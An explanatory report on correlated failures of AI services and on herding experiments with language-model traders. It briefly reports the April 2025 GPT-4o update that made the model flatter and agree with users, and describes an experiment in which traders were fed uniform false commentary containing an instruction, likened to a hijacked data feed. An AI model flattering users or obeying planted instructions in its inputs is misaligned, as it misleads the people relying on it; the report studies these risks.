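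One of the two explanations that circulated is shared infrastructure. SpaceXAI's failure in Memphis also affected partners who rent capacity from it, and Anthropic is one of its tenants. In May 2026, ITPro had reported a multi-billion-dollar deal under which Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre. Claude and Grok began to fail seven minutes apart. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions "Overloaded" errors from Claude, which would fit a sudden loss of machines, but only in an AI-written summary.

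A shared building is probably the best explanation for the Claude and Grok failures, but this account has gaps. SpaceXAI named neither the building nor the partners, and Anthropic also rents computing capacity from Amazon and Google. One Claude model failed briefly at 5:37, well before Grok's trouble. A shared building doesn't explain ChatGPT's failure, because nothing in these reports connects OpenAI to Memphis.

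The other explanation, which ITPro found among users of the social network X, is that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This fits the order of events, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, but it fits less well with OpenAI's stated cause, a routing error. A rush of new users could expose a weakness in routing or lead an engineer to make a hasty change, but routing errors also happen without a rush. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* records that on 24 June 2025 a wrongly configured rule sent requests to the wrong system for 13 minutes, and most requests to one widely used part of the API failed.

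Coincidence is also plausible. By Notebookcheck's count, OpenAI listed 60 incidents between 1 July and 3 September 2026, or nearly one a day. If they occurred at random times, the chance of at least one starting during Claude's three-hour outage would be about one in ten. Many of those incidents were presumably smaller than this one, so the chance of a comparable one would be lower, though problems may also be more likely on a busy weekday morning.

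A sharp rise in OpenAI's traffic between 6:23 and 7:43 would support the idea that users had moved to its services, while ordinary traffic would make that hard to believe. The obvious place to look for this evidence is the write-up that OpenAI later attached to its incident page.

The cause made little immediate difference to a customer with no working service. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models is little use when several are down. A firm with Google's Gemini as its backup could probably still have kept working, since Google acknowledged no incident, although some users reported problems.

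The public record of what customers did is thin, and most of it comes from universities. Duke University posted updates and declared the OpenAI problem resolved at 11:33 a.m. Pacific Time, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had closed its incident. University of Iowa ITS had seen no direct effect on its campus, but it advised people to try again in a few moments or to use other tools for critical tasks. That advice is reasonable for one university, but if every customer follows it, the failed service gets a great many repeated requests and its competitors get a sudden increase in users. No bank or insurer seems to have published a comparable account, although researchers have looked for effects of earlier ChatGPT outages on share trading.

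### What counts of bad days can show

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an attempt by Ookla, the company behind the fault-reporting site Downdetector, to measure how often AI services fail. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026 and counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

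The rise is too large to dismiss, but part of it comes from the method. Suppose a service has a median of 100 reports a day, and a day counts as bad if it has more than 1,000. If its user base then grows fivefold, an ordinary day may bring 500 reports, and a day with slightly more than twice that number will count as bad. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and averaged 2,830 a day in March 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. ChatGPT was already popular, so its threshold was much higher. It had only two bad days in early 2026, but it had four of the five largest spikes in the period, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

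User reports also reflect how many people notice a fault more than how serious it is. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT's reports peaked above 35,000, while Claude's reached about 1,400 and Grok's about 1,200, even though ChatGPT had the shortest outage. According to nocode.tech, Ookla's figures don't measure uptime. Downdetector also depends on systems it watches. Pingoru's *Ookla incident* (2025) reports that a Cloudflare failure in November 2025 disrupted the site for 22 hours.

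A more basic limitation is that Ookla's total doesn't show whether services had trouble on the same days. It adds up each service's bad days separately, so 51 could mean 51 days with one service in trouble or far fewer days with several.

The providers' own figures allow a rough test of whether outages coincide more often than they would by chance. In early September 2026, Notebookcheck found that OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. That is nearly eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and about 13 hours for Claude's website. If the outages were independent, both services would be expected to be down at the same time for about three minutes over the 90 days. On 3 September alone, their incidents overlapped for about an hour and a half.

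That gap suggests some connection, but it's weak evidence of a shared component. Neither service was completely down, and the percentages may give partial outages less weight. Outages may also cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. And nobody would have done this calculation for 3 September if the outages hadn't overlapped.

### Faults that trigger no alarm

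In August and early September 2025, Claude kept answering, but some of its answers got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models, according to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's post-mortem. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting on one type of chip, which corrupted the text of several models, including Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

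Users complained, but Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline. According to passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading the conversations where things had gone wrong. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

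The patchiness slowed the diagnosis, but it also limited how many customers could be affected at the same time. If ten banks had each sent Sonnet 4 one request in the worst hour, on average one or two would have reached the wrong servers, and the rest would have received normal answers from the same model.

A deliberate change to a model can affect its users more evenly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Results from its tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

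The danger that a shared error poses to a market depends on whether it pushes customers in the same direction, as well as on how many customers it affects. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering would have made it more inclined to agree with both optimistic and pessimistic investors, so it could have made both bolder without making them more alike. An update that made a model more pessimistic about bank shares would be more dangerous, because it would push everyone who asked about them in the same direction.

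OpenAI's customers could avoid some such changes, because the company also sold dated versions of its models through the API, which updates to ChatGPT didn't alter. Using a dated version protects a firm from an unwelcome update, but not from bugs like Anthropic's, which arose in the systems that run the models. Neither company said what decisions businesses had based on the bad answers, and they may have had no way to find out.

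### A model withdrawn by order

A model can also become unavailable without a technical fault. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported that October. The models became available again on 1 July.

A firm can often wait out a half-hour outage, but waiting is a poor plan when the service may be gone for weeks. Firms that relied on one of these models had to stop the work, give it to people or move it to another model. A replacement may answer the same question differently, and a firm might have little time to test it. If most customers chose the same replacement, they would all switch to it within a few days, so the loss of service could change their behaviour simultaneously.

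There seems to be no public account of what Anthropic's customers did in those 19 days. The episode shows that a government order can cut many firms off from a model at once, but it provides no evidence about whether those firms then acted alike.

### Retries, backlogs and overloaded backups

When a program gets no answer from a service, it usually sends the request again. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If it stops for a minute and every sender keeps trying, 48,000 requests will be waiting when it returns. With room for 200 extra requests a second, it needs four minutes to catch up. If it normally received 950 requests a second, it would need 19 minutes.

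An overload gets worse if programs resend their requests after only a short wait. A program that gives up after ten seconds and sends its request again leaves the old one in the queue. The service then spends time on answers that no program is waiting for, while new copies of the requests keep arriving. Engineers call this a retry storm. It can keep a service overloaded long after the original fault is gone, much as forced sales can continue after the bad news that started them.

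AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure on 20 September 2015, years before the 2025 outage. Storage servers couldn't get a reply from an internal directory and kept resending their requests. The directory became so busy that engineers had to pause the requests before they could add capacity to it.

OpenAI has had several failures in which many machines did the same thing at once:

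- In December 2024, new monitoring software made thousands of machines send demanding requests to OpenAI's control systems simultaneously. The resulting outage lasted about four hours and affected nearly all its products, according to Willison, in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.
- On 4 March 2026, as OpenAI reported, a scheduling system carried out a large batch of waiting tasks together, which reduced the capacity available to its models for about half an hour.
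- On 2 June 2026, an internal service opened connection after connection to a system that other products also needed, and used up shared capacity. OpenAI found that Codex then turned customers away as if they had exceeded their limits, because the component that enforced those limits was in trouble.

In each case, machines followed a shared rule that would have been harmless if only one of them had followed it. The funds that all sell after a 5% fall have the same problem. But these machines were all inside one company, whose engineers could see the whole system and change the rule.

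Switching to backup providers can spread an overload from one company to another. If three AI providers of equal size are each using 70% of their capacity and one fails, its customers might split equally between the other two, raising demand on each to 105% of capacity. If one of those two then collapses and everybody moves to the last provider, demand there reaches 210%. Had each provider started at 60%, the first failure would have raised the others to 90%, and neither would have been overloaded. Spare capacity therefore helps contain a failure, as buyers with cash do in a market.

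The customers in this example behave rather like depositors in a bank run. Each has good reason to hurry, and doing so makes things harder for the rest. The resemblance is closest when customers switch early because they expect a queue. It is weaker for most retrying software, which repeats a request on a timer without predicting whether a queue will form.

Overloads also differ from falling prices in important ways. An operator can refuse requests or empty a queue, as AWS did, and a deleted request puts no further pressure on the system. A stock exchange can pause trading, but an indebted fund will still owe its lender money when trading resumes. A service that recovers is as useful to its customers as before, whereas the quantitative funds of August 2007 couldn't win back all they had lost when prices recovered, because they had already sold. An overload directly harms only people who need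 the overloaded service, while a fall in share prices also hurts investors who never sold.

Silent faults and model changes most resemble herding in the broad sense, because firms continue to act and may make the same mistake. But a common input and similar actions are not enough to cause a crash. The mistakes would also have to push something the firms share, such as a price, in the same direction, and none of the recorded cases shows this.

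Overloaded backups come closest to repeating every step of a market crash. Many firms learn of the same failure, follow the same rule by switching to a backup, and strain the backup they now share. If it fails, they have to switch again. Something similar happened within one company's systems during AWS's failover. The only evidence so far of this happening between competing AI companies is the timing of ChatGPT's trouble on 3 September 2026, which a routing error and bad luck could also explain.

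## Laboratory tests of herding by people and by language models

In a laboratory, researchers can give participants different information and see how their decisions change, which investigators can't do with traders after a crash. Economists give each participant a private clue, show what the others have done, and check whether the participant ignores the clue to follow them. They designed these tests for people and have since run them on language models.

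### Marbles in an urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a guessing game and paid people for guessing correctly. The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) describes the game with three marbles. An urn holds either two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red, with equal probability. One at a time, participants draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. Later participants know all the earlier guesses but never see which marbles the earlier participants drew.

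Each draw matches the majority colour two times in three. As in the cascade model, once the first two guesses agree, everyone who follows should repeat that guess whatever they draw. One time in nine, the first two marbles are both the minority colour, and the whole group can then guess wrong.

People mostly followed the theory. When the early guesses favored one urn, a cascade usually formed. But people may have been counting guesses more than weighing evidence. In versions of the game where a simple count pointed to the wrong urn, up to half of the predictions were wrong.

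A correct guess earned the same reward no matter how many people had already made it. The game is therefore closer to Banerjee's restaurant example than to a stock market, where each purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

### Finance professionals and a moving price

*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2009) tested herding in a market where the price responds to orders. The 32 participants came from financial institutions in London and took part in groups of eight. According to Investment Executive, 47% were market analysts and 28% were traders.

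The group traded an asset worth either 0 or 100 lire, an invented currency. The price started at 50. A white signal suggested that the asset was worth 100 and a blue one that it was worth 0, and the signals were right 70% of the time. Buyers earned the asset's value minus the price, and sellers earned the price minus the value. Three lire were worth £1, so a person who bought at 50 made about £17 if the asset was worth 100, on top of a flat £70 for taking part.

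Before each trade, all eight people stated what order they would place for a white signal and for a blue one. A computer then picked one person, drew that person's signal and carried out the matching order. This showed directly who was ignoring their signal, because they gave the same order for both colours.

Cipriani and Guarino ran two versions, which differed in how far prices moved:

- **Full adjustment.** Everyone knows that there is news about the asset, and the price responds fully to each order. As in Avery and Zemsky's example, the best choice is always to follow one's own signal.
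- **Slow adjustment.** The price-setter assumes there is only a 15% chance of any news, treats most orders as noise and barely moves the price. Traders know that there is news, so the earlier orders tell them more than the price does. Following the crowd can then pay.

In Hansen and Lee's example of the slow version, the price is only 62 after four purchases, one sale and one turn without a trade. A trader who takes the earlier orders into account should value the asset at 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying makes sense either way.

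With full adjustment, the professionals disregarded their signal in about 31% of decisions, but little of this was herding. They declined to trade regardless of the signal in 12.3% of decisions and made the same trade regardless of it in 19%. Hansen and Lee couldn't recover from the published results exactly how many of those trades followed the crowd, so they estimated it by simulation. They put trades with the crowd at 4.9% of all decisions and trades against it at 8.9%, with the rest of the 19% made when earlier orders were evenly balanced. Investment Executive described the whole 19% as following the herd, which makes the professionals look about four times as prone to herding as they probably were.

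With slow adjustment, trades with the crowd rose only to about 6% by the same estimate. Following the crowd would have been the most profitable choice in nearly 40% of decisions, and the professionals did so in about a tenth of those cases. These splits are rough. In the simulation of this version, 2.4% of decisions still go against the crowd, whereas Cipriani and Guarino reported that such trades disappeared.

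In an earlier experiment with students, Cipriani and Guarino also found almost no herding when prices moved. People seem to copy others readily when the reward is fixed but rarely when the price already reflects what others have done, much as the theory predicts.

### The same market with language models

Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, gave the task to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon. All four date from 2024 or early 2025. Each model played all the traders in four sessions of eight turns, or about 256 decisions per model in each version of the market. At every turn, the prompt gave each trader the price, the earlier trades and that trader's own past answers.

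The table compares the professionals with the average of the four models, in percentages of all decisions.

| Decision | People, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed either signal | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
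| *of which with the crowd (estimated for people)* | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Traded opposite to both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

No model herded in either version, and Hansen and Lee conclude that trading on AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But the models' written explanations suggest a less reassuring reason for the result, which is that they mostly ignored the earlier trades. With no other information, a signal that is right 70% of the time makes the asset worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The models often used those values without adjusting them for the earlier trades.

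With full adjustment, this led the agents to trade against the crowd. In one session, a run of sales had lowered the price to about 15, and two agents chose to buy whether their signal was good or bad. They valued the asset at 30 even with a bad signal, overlooking the evidence that had pushed the price down.

With slow adjustment, the price usually stayed between 30 and 70. In that range, an agent that ignores everyone else will buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one, which Hansen and Lee classify as rational. So the 97% in the table may come from the same oversight. Claude 3.7 chose to sell on a bad signal when the price was 62, and calculated a profit of about 32 lire. It should have valued the asset at 83 even with that signal, so selling would lose about 21 lire on average.

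Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify the written explanations. In about 63% of them, the model calculated the asset's value from the signal alone. Between 10% and 24%, depending on the version, mentioned earlier trades or the market's direction. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Llama 3 mentioned other people's trades much more often than the other models, but with slow adjustment it followed its signal every time.

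They also tested a fixed price, the condition closest to the urn game. The models followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although following the crowd would have been better in over a third of them. Anderson and Holt's participants usually recognised when following the crowd was better. If the models avoided herding because they inferred too little from other people's trades, more capable models might herd more.

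### Telling the models to make money

Hansen and Lee told some agents that they were professional traders trained to maximise profit, and others that they were robo-advisers or perfectly rational. These agents behaved much like the original ones, as did agents told that each lira was worth £1 million. Herding was also at or close to zero with ten sessions instead of four, or 20 turns instead of eight.

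Adding a note to the prompt at each turn did change the models' behaviour. The note stated when it was best to "follow the herd" and buy or sell regardless of the signal. Hansen and Lee call this version "optimal AI" and use it to represent the tuning a trading firm might do. But the note gave the models the answer, which a real firm wouldn't know and the professionals weren't given.

With the note and slow adjustment, the models herded in 47% of decisions on average, and the average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 lire. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40% and Nova Pro in none. If many firms used a trading assistant built on Claude 3.5, one line added by its vendor might switch them all from ignoring the crowd to following it.

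Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the results barely changed. When they reversed the colours, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, although the instructions stated what each colour meant. Claude 3.7 gave much the same answers as before. Hansen and Lee treat Claude 3.5's errors as evidence that models have absorbed human associations. For firms that share a model, these errors are also the most worrying result in the study, because all the copies of Claude 3.5 made the same mistake without copying one another.

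The 2026 version of the study uses simulation to extend the market to 100 turns. Prices approach the asset's true value faster when traders behave as the models ordinarily do than when they behave as the professionals did. With the "optimal" models, the final price is within 0.13 lire of the true value in at least three quarters of runs, but in the worst run it is off by almost the full 100 lire. In the few bad runs, a wrong signal set off a cascade. The simulation still gives every trader a separate signal and assumes that the share of traders behaving in each way stays constant.

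### Leaving a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put AI investors in a situation closer to a run. A fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them must choose whether to redeem now or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out, so each departure hurts those who remain. If W investors redeem, staying pays

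2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, which runs from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment, is the strength of the fund's investments.

| θ | Payoff from staying if nobody else redeems | Payoff from staying if all 29 others redeem | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Redeem |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | Depends on the others |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Stay |

When θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76, each investor does best to stay if the others stay and to leave if the others leave. Danielsson and Uthemann's institutions face the same kind of choice.

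Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first was a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error. It keeps a score for each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the higher score, and adjusts that score towards the payoff it gets. They trained the Q-learning investors for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The language-model investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1. Each copy received the same prompt in a separate request, at a setting meant to minimise randomness, with no training rounds or information about what the others chose. Anand and colleagues ran this test three times.

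The Q-learning investors and the copies of R1 all redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and stayed when it was above the upper limit. Between those limits, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at θ = 0.56, the point at which staying becomes worthwhile for someone who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. In that range, some copies of R1 redeemed while others stayed.

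Anand and colleagues then added default risk by having the fund pay double with probability θ and otherwise nothing, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model investors made almost the same choices as before. The Q-learning investors kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, although staying was the better choice from 0.76 up, whatever the others did.

The cause is the way the program updates its scores. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and a Q-learning investor has correctly scored staying at 1.60. Each default cuts that score by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. Five successive defaults happen only about once in 3,000 tries, but the program encounters each value of θ thousands of times. Once it starts redeeming, it receives the good payoffs that would correct the score only when it tries staying at random, which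 it does less and less often. Each investor who redeems also lowers the payoff from staying for the others.

Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after a cat that burns itself on a stove and never sits on one again, even a cold one. The effect depends on the size of the loss. When a defaulting fund returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the same average payoff, the switching point fell by about 0.2 and the excess redemptions in the strongest funds disappeared.

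The language-model investors had a different difficulty, which was predicting what the others would do. The arithmetic in their written reasoning was nearly perfect. At θ = 0.6, for example, they worked out that staying is no longer worthwhile once 20 others leave. But their predictions of the others' behaviour varied. At θ = 0.55, some assumed that everyone would see the benefit of staying, so they stayed too. Others redeemed because they assumed that people would play safe, treated the two outcomes as equally likely or prepared for the worst.

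This disagreement vanished when each investor received a slightly inaccurate private reading of θ instead of the true value. All the copies then reasoned that the others would stay if their readings were above some cutoff and leave if they were below it. With θ at 0.55 and readings off by up to 0.05, 14 stayed and 16 left because their readings differed.

Fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming when Anand and colleagues removed all mention of a fund from the prompt and called the choices A and B. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models cautious about money. Firms that use the same standard prompt might therefore share a bias that comes partly from its wording.

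### Copying others and deciding alike

Herding experiments test whether agents disregard their own information after seeing what others did, so they can fail to detect when copies of one model act alike without seeing each other's choices.

With slow adjustment, Claude 3.5 followed its signal in 100% of decisions. If 32 copies received the same bad signal at the same price, they would probably all sell, but their herding rate would be zero because each would be following its own signal. Going by their stated choices, at least half of the professionals would sell and at least a sixth wouldn't trade. The professionals would therefore put less one-sided pressure on the price, even though they herd more than the model does.

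The effective number of independent decision-makers measures the difference. Suppose 32 agents always follow their signals and never copy each other. If each gets a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, their trades have a correlation of 0.16, because all the signals partly reflect the same truth, and the group is equivalent to about 5.4 independent traders. If they all get one common signal, the correlation is 1 and the group is equivalent to a single trader.

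Hansen and Lee acknowledge this distinction and say that model monoculture is not their focus, but one of their conclusions depends on the distinction. They suggest that because AI agents rely on private information, AI could make reactions to news more varied. In the experiment, a computer drew a new signal for each trade. Ten funds that use one model to read the same company report may instead receive versions of the same signal, and relying on it more heavily would then make their reactions more alike.

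Anand and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since 30 copies with identical prompts still disagreed. But they disagreed only when the best choice depended on what the others did. When θ was low enough to make redeeming clearly best, every copy redeemed. Copies of a shared model could therefore be unpredictable in borderline cases but all make the same choice when the answer seems clear, even if it only seems clear because the model has made a mistake, as Claude 3.5 did with the colours.

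The prompts also didn't tell R1 that the other investors were copies of it. An investor who knew this might reason that the others would probably choose as it did, which favours staying when θ is above 0.5. It is unclear whether real trading systems would reason that way, or would even know which model their competitors use.

Neither experiment includes borrowed money, so no investor has to sell because a price has fallen. Hansen and Lee's agents each trade one unit once per round, and a formula sets the price. The mutual fund experiment has some feedback, since the fund must sell assets at a loss to pay investors who leave, which makes staying less attractive. But the language-model investors choose only once, so they can't respond to others leaving. Testing how copies of a model behave in a falling market would require letting them trade repeatedly at prices that depend on their trades.

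## Simulated markets with AI traders

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 simulate repeated trading in markets where AI systems place a growing proportion of the orders. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had language models trade a single asset. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers that run on a few providers' models and manage savings invested in 20 stocks. Ross and colleagues attribute the danger to reasoning that the models share, whereas Kohli attributes most of it to automatic risk rules that would cause trouble whichever models the advisers used.

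### Two parts of every order

Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. Buying it pushes the price towards its value, and Ross and colleagues call this part of a trader's behaviour corrective. The rest of the order might come from a recent trend, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash, and they call that part non-corrective. It may be perfectly sensible. The label means only that it doesn't follow from the gap between price and value. In symbols,

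order = λ × (value − price) + residual

where λ is the slope of the straight line that best fits a trader's orders to the gap. If λ is 1.5, a gap of $20 predicts an order for 30 shares. A model that buys only 24, because the price has been falling, has a residual of −6.

Residuals mostly cancel out in a large crowd unless they are correlated. To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, varying the gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted what the model's own fitted line predicted, and compared the residuals across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a ranking based on users' votes. Having the same provider made no significant difference.

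The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models would not bring it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' residuals, so on this measure the average of a very large group of models varies about as much as the average of two independent traders.

The link with capability is less secure than the number of pairs would imply, because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can shift the result. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, ranks second from bottom on the test but third from top in the users' ranking. Whichever seven models were compared, only three pairs share a provider, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing one.

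Averaging five answers also removes random variation, so single answers from the same models would probably agree less. However, Qiu and Han (2026) argue from theory in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* that models' answers can differ in calm markets and still converge under stress. If so, an average over many scenarios may understate the correlation in a crisis.

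### More AI traders, better prices

Ross and colleagues then built a market that runs for 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds and drops to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model trade alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. The models receive the current price, recent prices, their own cash and share holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The price rises when buy orders exceed sell orders and falls when they don't.

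With all three AI models tested, the price moved closer to the true value as AI traders replaced more of the random traders.

| Model, with no random traders left | λ | Average distance between price and value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Less mispricing remained when the models traded more aggressively against it. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded the most cautiously and left the most mispricing.

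The improvement is not very surprising, because the models had an estimate of the asset's value and the random traders had none. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, also found that language models priced an asset near its known value and used less varied strategies than people do.

Results are more mixed when models have to calculate an asset's value themselves. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran markets in which 20 copies of one model traded a share that paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, while cash earned 5%. The share was therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05, or 14. Copies of DeepSeek V3 priced it almost exactly, while copies of GPT-4o Mini typically mispriced it by about 10. Pairing a bubble-prone model with a steadier one reduced the mispricing in some markets, but in others the mispricing was about as bad as with the bubble-prone model alone. Some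 models therefore fail to reason accurately together even when nobody misleads them.

### The same false story for everyone

In their last experiment, Ross and colleagues did mislead the models. Each round, every AI trader read eight pieces of market commentary, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, a trader who believed the commentary would value the asset at about 92 to 96 and sell, although buying would have corrected the price.

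With only AI traders in the market, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders. Under bland, mixed commentary, every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction. Under the false commentary, 68% of the Gemini model's orders did so, as did 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, which is below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

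This is good evidence that copies of a model can turn from correcting a price to distorting it when they all read the same thing. But the commentary included an instruction, and nothing contradicted it for 100 rounds, so the test resembles a hijacked data feed more than a bad week of news. The test also doesn't address the claim in the paper's title, which links the correlation from the 64 scenarios to the damage in the market, because the market experiments covered only three models, one at a time. Sonnet's poor accuracy fits that claim, but the false commentary raised volatility less for Sonnet than for the other two models.

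Some of the common behaviour in the simulated market also comes from its design. Unlike real firms, which start from different portfolios, the traders all start with the same cash and shares, so they run out of one or the other at about the same time. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main thing that different model families share in the simulation.

### Advisers to millions of clients

Kohli's advisers are simulated agents that follow fixed rules, not language models. Each manages one client's mix of cash and shares in 20 large US companies. Kohli generates the underlying returns by joining random stretches of real returns from 1990 to 2022, each about 20 trading days long. The advisers' orders then push prices away from the path those returns would produce. In the main version, the advisers' clients together own 5% of the market.

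The advisers can end up acting alike through three channels:

- **Shared data and risk models.** Every adviser estimates volatility from the same prices in the same way.
- **Shared views.** Clients of one provider get similar opinions about shares, and different providers' opinions partly coincide.
- **Synchronised automation.** Half of the advisers reduce a client's shares when estimated volatility goes above a target. Three in ten halve them when the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. Trades go through at once, and clients consult their advisers more often after big market moves.

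For the second channel, Kohli calculates an effective number of independent investors. The model assumes that 40% of the variation in a client's advice comes from personal circumstances and 60% from the provider's model, so two clients of one provider have views with a correlation of 0.6. For clients of different providers, Kohli multiplies this by 0.48, the figure from Ross and colleagues, which gives about 0.29. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, and at the measured market shares two clients picked at random have the same provider about 66% of the time. The average correlation is

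0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.29 ≈ 0.49

and the effective number is 1 / 0.49, or about 2.0, however many million clients there are. This is close to the 2.2 that *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports for ten forecasting agents that run on different models, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model.

The figure of 2.0 takes one of its main inputs from Ross and colleagues' paper, so it doesn't independently confirm their result. The 40% for personal circumstances is an assumption, and raising it to 80% would lift the effective number to about six. The market share is also uncertain. Kohli uses figures from Statcounter (2026), which counts visits that chatbots send to other websites, a poor guide to who takes financial advice from them. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) uses a different measure and puts ChatGPT's share at roughly half the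 market. That share would give an effective number between about 2.3 and 2.7, so this uncertainty matters less than the one about personal circumstances. Even an unlimited number of equal providers would raise the effective number only to 3.5, because their models partly agree.

### Why shared views mostly move money between shares

In Kohli's model, most opinions are preferences for one share over another, so the whole market doesn't move sharply whenever the advisers' views change, even if the advisers behave like two investors.

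For example, a client might have $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in cash. If the model rates bank shares lower, the adviser might sell $5,000 of them and buy $5,000 of other shares. When a million clients do this together, bank shares fall and other shares rise, but the market as a whole hardly moves. If the client's volatility target is 12% and estimated volatility rises to 15%, the adviser cuts the shareholding to 12/15 of its size, or $48,000. It sells $12,000 across all the shares and keeps the cash, so no purchase offsets the sale.

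Kohli measures market-wide selling by how far the advisers' own trading pushes down the share index over five days, and uses the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This "tail selling" was 0.62% when the advisers' clients owned 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Moving from fully independent views to a single provider did not increase it. When advisers acted strongly on their opinions, a single provider produced less tail selling than independent views did, 1.44% compared with 2.05%.

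That reduction probably reflects how the model sets prices. The effect on a share's price grows with the square root of the net buying or selling that the market has not yet absorbed, so an extra sale matters less when trading in that share is already lopsided. Shared opinions make trading lopsided in many shares, which weakens the effect of later market-wide sales. When Kohli made price effects proportional to orders instead, the reduction shrank by more than two thirds and could have been due to chance.

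Daily checks and instant trading mattered more than who supplied the opinions. Kohli compared the AI advisers with traditional automated ones that had identical opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. The AI advisers caused between 1.5 and 1.9 times as much tail selling. At a 5% market share, the estimate was 1.82 ± 0.79, so the true difference there could be small.

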